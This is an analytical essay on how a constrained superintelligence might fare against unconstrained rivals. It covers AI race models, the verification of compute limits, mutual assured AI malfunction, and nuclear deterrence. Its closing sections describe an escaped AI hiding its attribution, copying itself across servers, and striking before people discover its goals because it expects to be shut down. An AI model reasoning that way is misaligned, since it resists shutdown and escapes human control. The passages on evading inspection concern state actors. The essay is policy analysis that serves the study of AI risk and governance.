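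Defenders also have to protect everything at once. If there are 100 ways into a system and each has a 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. The essay proposes several overlapping layers of defence, but it acknowledges that they might fail if an attacker could take over by succeeding in only one field, such as building a weapon of mass destruction. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers today, computer security as moderately favouring them, and most other fields as unclear or dependent on circumstances. It describes these ratings as speculative.

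One successful attack is often not enough to win, though. In 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, killing five people, and announced that it had to be lucky only once while she would have to be lucky always. That described an attacker's advantage well, but if she had died, Britain would have had a new prime minister within days. Criminals have always been able to ignore the laws that bind the police, but in most countries they haven't taken over, because the police have far more people and money, and nearly everyone they ask for help is allowed to give it.

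A constrained superintelligence could have similar advantages. The same essay mentions money, manpower, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Cullen O'Keefe also argues that humans, as the incumbents, begin as the defenders. An AI that wanted to use nuclear weapons, for example, would first have to seize them from the people already guarding them. Byrnes acknowledges that killing everyone would be suicidal for an escaped AI while it still depended on people. But he thinks this dependence might last only years, and that an AI could entrench itself before the dependence ended.

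Byrnes argues that a small force can win without a direct fight. When Cortés landed in Yucatán, the native population outnumbered his men 5,000 to 1, yet he ended up in control. But he fought alongside many thousands of indigenous allies who hated the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of his enemies. His victory is evidence that a large population may not act as one side, so R can be misleading. An escaped AI that persuaded governments or companies to help it might face a much smaller lead than its own resources suggest.

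A small difference in ability can also become decisive suddenly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes planning traps, in which a move looks attractive unless you can foresee its consequences many decisions later. If the danger appears only after 20 decisions, a system that can look 21 decisions ahead can set the trap, and one that can look only 19 ahead will fall into it, despite being just 10% worse. The paper does not claim that AI will advance in such jumps. It also considers the possibility that capability improves gradually as resources increase, in which case small leads would matter far less.

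A large head start seems to give good protection against a rival that has to work with stolen money and hacked computers, because defenders can notice losses and recover from them. It gives much less protection against an attack that needs few resources and does irreversible harm, such as a deliberately released plague. A side 100 times larger has more laboratories to make a vaccine, but it may also have many more people to protect.

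### A race that the smallest lead decides

So far, each side's precautions have been fixed, but competitors in a race may abandon theirs because they are afraid of losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

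A small μ means that teams are close in capability, so recklessness can decide the race. Suppose one of two teams insists on complete safety while the other lowers its safety by 0.1. The careful team wins about 47% of the time if μ is 3, but only about 12.5% of the time if μ is 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety the teams choose at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. In return, it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

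s = μ / (e n)

or complete safety if that is more than 1. More teams make each one less careful, because a team that rarely wins has little to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the largest risks. A team with capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If every team's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can prevent the challenge by lowering its safety to Δ/e, where winning and losing are worth the same to the second team. When the enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

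The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 3 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's | 30% | 54% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing falls from 40% to zero. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

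The most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, and it depends heavily on the rule that the smallest lead always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a less rigid rule. When neither side gives up safety for speed, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>)

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, Δ is the front-runner's lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. With a lead of 0.1, the front-runner is almost certain to win if σ is 0.01, but has a 73% chance if σ is 0.1 and only about a 52% chance if σ is 1. A small handicap hardly matters in the last case.

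In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine how such uncertainty affects safety. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Learning about rivals makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. In a plainer summary, *Information in risky technology races*, they conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages, though they warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

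Newer work also gives reasons to doubt that ignorance is safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace, because a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't easily tell whether the rival is also holding back.

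In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded both to their opponent's last choice and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. AI companies and governments may behave differently, but if they don't, the further ahead a constrained side is, the more tempted its rivals may be to drop whatever constraints they still have.

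## How many unconstrained rivals would there be, and could they be seen?

A constrained side can rely on a hundredfold lead only if it knows who its rivals are and roughly how big they are. Governments have mostly known this about their nuclear rivals. Eighty-one years after the first bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

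Nuclear programmes are hard to hide mainly because of the material they need. A bomb needs either plutonium made in a reactor or uranium with a far higher share of uranium-235 than the 0.7% found in nature. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much used to require enormous plants, and one wartime enrichment building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. Most nuclear states have also tested their weapons. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, although it was smaller than a kiloton.

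Nuclear secrecy has sometimes worked. Israel has never openly tested a weapon, and inspectors have missed secret work for years. Enrichment also became easier to hide, because gas centrifuges use about 2% of the electricity that the method used at Oak Ridge needed. Iran put a centrifuge plant inside a mountain. But centrifuges took about three decades to spread, and they did not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs.

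### Inspections that reveal too much

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have military and civilian applications. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), point out that this alone can't prevent an agreement, because every modern arms control deal limits something with a civilian use. They compare 24 technologies on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

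Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. If the technology is in use everywhere, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's model of inspections centres on this conflict between inspecting closely enough and protecting secrets, and Vaynman and Volpe trace part of it to the technology itself.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
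|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles | Warships, aircraft |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

States have agreed on limits in three of these four cells. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the dead zone, because negotiations over almost every technology in it failed. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because few industries use it, so a state can let inspectors into an enrichment plant without showing them much else.

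AI seems to belong in the dead zone on both features, next to cyber weapons. The same model can help a bank find flaws in its own software and help an army attack somebody else's. A company can use its chips to answer customers' questions one week and to train a new system the next. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might also learn the company's methods and see its customers' data.

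This problem has already come up between a company and evaluators it invited in. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A government would presumably be at least as reluctant to show such evidence to a hostile state.

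However, Vaynman and Volpe study agreements that limit military uses of a technology but not civilian ones. A limit on superintelligence could apply to every project, civilian or military. Inspectors would then only need to determine whether a project was big enough to build superintelligence, which is easier to see than its purpose.

### What gives a large AI project away

The leading AI developers are about as easy to count as the nuclear states. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models in one widely used ranking were closed, meaning only their makers had the trained parameters. The next four were open-weight. Perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are within about six months of the leaders.

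They depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. China is trying to build its own supply, but Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They wrote the analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs.

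The buildings are very easy to see. In its September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which needs about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to examine one of China's largest sites. The images show that villages were cleared to make room for it. Cottier and Bye estimate that the site has up to 286 megawatts for AI but only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

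The Chinese site therefore has up to 30% of the American one's power but a much smaller share of its computing capacity. Observers can use satellites to help estimate a site's power, but to estimate its computing capacity they also have to know which chips are inside.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that data centres of a gigawatt or more are easier to find than enrichment plants, because they are visible from space and give off unmistakable heat. This seems right for the largest sites but not for smaller ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count found more than 24 gigawatts across over 1,000 facilities, an average of about 24 megawatts each.

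The location of a chip doesn't show who is using it, either. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, says Chinese customers have remote access this year to computing capacity in foreign data centres equivalent to about a million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Those data centres' owners could check what their customers are doing, but someone would have to require them to.

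### Could inspectors check the chips?

Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, so most proposals for verification start with them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker compared verifying AI treaties with verifying three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before. First, though, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up an incomplete system early so that they could expand it quickly in a crisis.

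Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do the checking in the same year. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. They wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked m of them, their chance of finding at least one would be about

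1 − (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>

If 1% of the chips were involved, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however many chips there were. But sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater who evaded one might still be caught by another. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. They said that most of the technology had yet to be built or seriously tested.

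The blog Continuations suggested a much cruder approach in 2026, in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. They would declare their large sites, account for their chips and admit inspectors, much as states do with nuclear plants. The limit is easier for rivals to accept because it requires little inspection of what the chips are doing. However, companies could still use their existing chips to build something dangerous.

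Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that AI inspectors have tools as reliable as those of nuclear inspectors. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement. Nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction, with a similar measurement, that an AI model is harmless. Inspectors can avoid this problem by counting chips, as long as dangerous models need a lot of them.

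### Training runs that get smaller

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, AI would take a little over two years to match the fiftyfold saving that centrifuges brought to uranium enrichment.

Anthropic has since published evidence that computing power is a poor guide to a model's ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of how well its models predict text before later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with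 fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

California and New York laws use the same figure to define a frontier model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single training run. Anthropic has recommended since June that governments lower it to 10<sup>25</sup>.

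A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations doesn't need a giant site. An H100 can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If developers got 40% of that, about 29,000 H100s could finish the run in 100 days. They would use roughly 40 megawatts, which is about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and less than the power of two average Chinese data centres in Everlyn and colleagues' count. The foreign capacity that Chinese customers rent could support more than 30 such runs at once.

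If efficiency improves by a factor a each year, a model that takes C operations today will take only C/a<sup>t</sup> after t years. It drops below a threshold of D operations after

t = ln(C/D) / ln a

With sixfold gains, a threshold ten times lower buys only about 15 more months. Matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would require the following:

| Years later | Operations | H100s for a 100-day run | Approximate power |
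|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 130 | 200 kilowatts |

A 200-kilowatt project could not be found from space by its heat. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that everyone could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them.

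There are good reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Verification depends on how many operations the dangerous models need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, one of the strongest, took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, repeating it with methods three times as efficient would still take 10<sup>26</sup>.

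Small projects may also benefit less from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only a little, or even do harm, in small training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times as efficient. An estimate of progress based on the largest models could therefore overstate a hidden project's capabilities.

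A training run is only the last step in developing a model. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating data. A newcomer would need far more than 29,000 chips to discover everything that Anthropic had learned first, though one who stole that knowledge might not. Hatz recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas in AI would leak to rival teams and keep them close behind, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs.

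### Copies of a finished model

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviets still needed a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, and they didn't test a bomb until August 1949. If Fuchs had stolen a bomb instead, the Soviets would have had only one, and the Americans would have noticed it was missing.

Nuclear technology has no counterpart to copying a finished AI model, which gives a thief the product itself without the work of training it. The owner still has the original, so nothing is missing. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a portable drive, and the thief can make a thousand more copies for almost nothing.

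Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its parameters are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match the best closed models then available to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot released on 4 November, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out in December. Most of the other releases he lists were also between two and six months behind, which fits Mozilla's estimate of about four months.

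Companies also have better models that they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so the real lag is longer. 机器之心 reports that a Claude model that Anthropic had internally in September scored 181.8 on its own index of ability, while Anthropic's best public model in December scored 179.4. If the company building the first superintelligence kept it private, open-weight developers might take much longer than four months to match it. Those developers might also stop releasing their best models, for commercial reasons or because a government told them to.

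If none of that happened, the possible unconstrained rivals would expand from perhaps a dozen companies to anyone who could run the model. Whoever downloaded it could retrain it to drop its constraints. Many copies working for one owner are one rival, but copies that different people had retrained for different purposes would be separate rivals.

A copy still needs chips to run on, though. A criminal running a stolen superintelligence on ten servers would have the same software as its developer but far less computing power, so the criminal's system could do much less work. Inspectors who could see only the large data centres would still know where most of the computing power was. That is probably enough if a rival has to outgrow the constrained side to beat it, but not if ten servers are enough to design a plague.

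### Finding the first one and finding all the others

Noticing the first superintelligence is a different task from noticing every later one, and the evidence about AI's visibility mostly concerns the first.

The first will probably appear at a well-known company, in a data centre that is already on satellite images. But outsiders may not know what the company has achieved, because it can finish a model and tell nobody, whereas a nuclear test shakes the ground. The public learned in December that Anthropic already had that stronger model in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what is happening inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them, which could fix much of this problem for those two companies. Governments could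 largely solve it if they wanted to, because they know which companies and data centres to inspect.

Finding every later superintelligence is much harder. Suppose inspectors have a 98% chance each year of finding every forbidden project in time. Their chance of never failing is 82% over ten years and 36% over fifty. They would also have to keep improving to maintain that 98%, because the projects would keep shrinking. Nuclear inspectors have had an easier time, since a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium.

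AI may have a similar minimum, but nobody knows where it is. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are probably enough to match what the human brain does. At that rate, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 30, about as many as 300 H100s running for 100 days. If no training method could manage with far fewer, inspectors would always have at least a small cluster to look for. But the minimum might be far lower, and this figure leaves out the great deal that the brain inherits from evolution.

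In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, a 16-chip cluster could match the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model in a little over four years. If the first superintelligence took a thousand times as many operations, the same cluster could match it after about eight years. To prevent this, the draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. That would slow the gains, but research is even harder to monitor than chips because a few people can do some of it with a whiteboard.

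A constrained superintelligence might make the search much easier. It could examine every satellite image and shipping record, and might notice patterns that no human inspector would. Its rivals could use AI to hide, but they would start with less of it. But the inspectors would still need permission to look. Sixteen chips can sit in a university laboratory, a hospital or a small company's office, and searching all such places would be far more intrusive than anything states have accepted for nuclear weapons.

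## Could unconstrained rivals be deterred or bargained with?

The most powerful unconstrained rivals, such as another government's superintelligence project, would probably be the easiest to find, even if inspectors never find the last sixteen chips. The constrained side may not have to outcompete such a rival if it can frighten the owners into stopping or offer them something better.

### What nuclear deterrence could and couldn't prevent

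Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence gets much of the credit, though luck and moral revulsion probably helped.

A nuclear threat deters an attack only if the victim would know who attacked, still have weapons to retaliate with, and be able to destroy something the attacker's leaders care about. During the Cold War, satellites and radar could track missiles from launch, so there was little doubt about who had fired them. Submarines hid well enough that some would have survived even a huge surprise attack. The leaders on both sides cared about their cities, their power and their own lives. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable line, that the weapons don't launch themselves, and that both sides understand all this.

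Deterrence has been much less successful at stopping countries from building nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that North Korea and others gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop them. Even an attack may only delay a programme. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that lasted until the Gulf War of 1991.

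It is easier to deter a country from using nuclear weapons than from building them. A launch is a single obvious act, and a country that has just lost its cities has little reason not to retaliate. Building a bomb takes years of ambiguous steps, and a country that threatens war over any one of them has a great deal to lose by carrying out the threat.

Deterrence has a poor record of preventing countries from developing nuclear weapons. The world could live with this failure because a country with a new bomb still had to fear retaliation from other nuclear powers. A superintelligence might let its owner win outright, and then nobody could retaliate, so deterrence might have to prevent its development.

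### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter unconstrained rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

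*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. If every power expects this, none of them will gain much by trying, and they may all hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the dangerous project before its owner can use it. The threatening state therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive the other side's superintelligence, provided it acts early enough.

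The threats escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to missiles aimed at data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether those measures are enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are vulnerable enough for this to work. Leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. But to maintain the arrangement, states would have to agree on the steps of escalation, keep talking about what would provoke them, let each other check what they were doing, and keep their projects vulnerable to sabotage. The original proposal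 also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one wouldn't kill many civilians.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* points out that the condition about security requires a project's defences to be strong enough to keep the model away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project.

### Where would the line be?

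Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty with the 16-chip limit, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Companies also hand research over to AI gradually. If AI does 60% of the work this year and 65% next year, no single step looks like a reason to start a war.

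Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold.

This is a fair point about power grids, but a line against automating AI research is harder to stay clear of. A rival can stay well clear of the grid line by not attacking the grid, whereas every better programming tool takes an AI company a little closer to automating research. MIRI would move the line back to something inspectors can count, such as advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. That would be clearer, but it would restrict much AI that nobody considers dangerous, and states would give up more by complying.

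Even a clear line is useful only if states can tell when somebody has crossed it, and projects may be hidden, spread over many sites or hard to interpret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states could both raise false alarms and miss real advances. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, as many officials missed the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek before January 2025.

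False alarms could outnumber correct detections even if intelligence services were good at spotting attempts at superintelligence. Suppose one large project in 50 is such an attempt, and the services flag 90% of the real attempts and 5% of the harmless projects. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged projects would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections to reduce it. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to admit inspectors. MIRI calls this circular because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and a believable threat to get the inspections. States might avoid this if each side starts with what its spies already know and demands a little more access each time. But that takes years, and it only works if the spies can see something to begin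 with.

### Too fast to stop, or too costly to stop?

David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion could take only a few weeks, in which case a rival might finish before anybody had decided what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. But governments have to act on what they fear as well as on what is likely. AI Frontiers describes how each side could decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack if a breakthrough seems near. The shorter the expected warning, the more tempting it is to strike on weak evidence.

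Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that the MIRI author had seen, players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it.

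How reliable sabotage needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses C if somebody sabotages it, where C counts only losses it could have avoided by stopping voluntarily. If sabotage works with probability s, the project isn't worth starting when

s > G / (G + C)

If the prize is 20 times the loss, C, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that a state that stops loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage, which is the project. In that case C is close to zero, and the state might as well try.

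Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it refused every request for inspection while its rivals escalated, they would also learn how dangerous its intentions were. Sabotage might therefore be worth doing even when it doesn't deter. To raise C by much, though, rivals have to threaten more than the project, such as the power grid or the army, and those threats are near the top of the escalation ladder.

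The most severe threats are also dangerous for the side making them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders guessed this, they would ignore China's threat. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which looks favourably on deterrence, accepts that if projects became very resistant to hidden sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

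*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. The outlook improves when the model includes risks that build up and threaten both players, such as losing control of the AI. Each state then has a selfish reason to slow down, because its own success might destroy it.

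MAIM seems most believable during a short period when two governments each have a few enormous data centres and both fear the same thing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can build something more stable. MAIM would do almost nothing about a stolen model running on ten servers in an unknown city.

Other researchers at RAND would rather make a rival's breakthrough survivable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who develops advanced AI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A constrained side could rely on resilience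 without finding every rival in time, as long as there is some way to survive a rival's superintelligence.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter a country with superintelligence?

The nuclear arsenals that several countries already have are the most obvious way they might survive a rival's superintelligence. If the United States built a superintelligence but China could still destroy American cities, the United States couldn't simply impose its will. The same would be true if the roles were reversed.

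Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains why this protection might fail. Today, no country can destroy a great power's nuclear forces in a single strike, because it doesn't know where all the mobile launchers and submarines are, and its missiles aren't fast and accurate enough to destroy every silo in time. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The country with better AI could then build what it needed for such a strike quickly and cheaply, and the other country couldn't build defences fast enough.

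But the attacker would have to be extraordinarily effective. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attack destroys each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

An attacker that can destroy 95% of the 200 launchers is still almost certain to suffer retaliation. But as that share rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of escaping retaliation goes from poor to good, so deterrence could look solid for years and then weaken rapidly. Missile defences would also help the attacker, because they could shoot down the last few missiles. And the launchers might not fail independently. If the attacker disabled the system that sends launch orders, it could put them all out of action at once.

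An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. AI might detect submarines from their wakes or tiny changes in water temperature, but it could also help hide them. Swarms of underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and fake images could mislead the enemy's satellites. Methods of hiding and finding nuclear forces have been catching up with each other since the nuclear age began. The essay argues that decisive leads are therefore likely to be brief and hard to recognise at the time, which might make leaders reluctant to bet their country on one.

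These two views conflict less than they seem to. The Modern War Institute's argument works best when both sides have good AI, while the Foundation for American Innovation worries about what happens when only one does. A constrained superintelligence would fall between these two cases, because it would be worse than its rival but far better than people at designing decoys and checking command systems for weaknesses.

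In this contest, the defender might not need to match the attacker, because the attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's weapons, while the defender only has to keep a few hidden. Deterrence would probably survive a constraint that made the defender 20% worse at hiding weapons, but it might not survive one that delayed the defender's decoys until after the attack.

Surviving nuclear weapons would deter only an attacker that feared their use. The threat could restrain a government that used a superintelligence to attack its neighbours, but it might have no effect on a superintelligence that no longer obeyed any government.

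### Deterring the AI itself

The three conditions for nuclear deterrence would all be hard to meet with an AI system that had escaped its owners. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI could imitate another country's methods or act through a swarm with no clear operator, so people might not know which system had attacked them. If the system had copies on servers in several countries, a threat to delete one copy would have little effect. Even its makers might not know what it valued, which would make it harder to threaten than a person whose attachments are known.

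An unconstrained superintelligence would have something to lose while it still depended on people for electricity and chips. They could threaten to shut down the power stations and factories that supplied it. A shutdown would also hurt people terribly, but nuclear deterrence has always relied on threats that would be terrible to carry out.

Deterrence also requires a promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies. If a burglar expects the police to shoot him whether or not he surrenders, he has no reason to surrender. People normally switch off or retrain an AI with unacceptable goals, so the AI might expect this however well it behaved. It would then have nothing to gain by holding back, and a good reason to act before anyone discovered its goals.

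### Could rights make peace pay?

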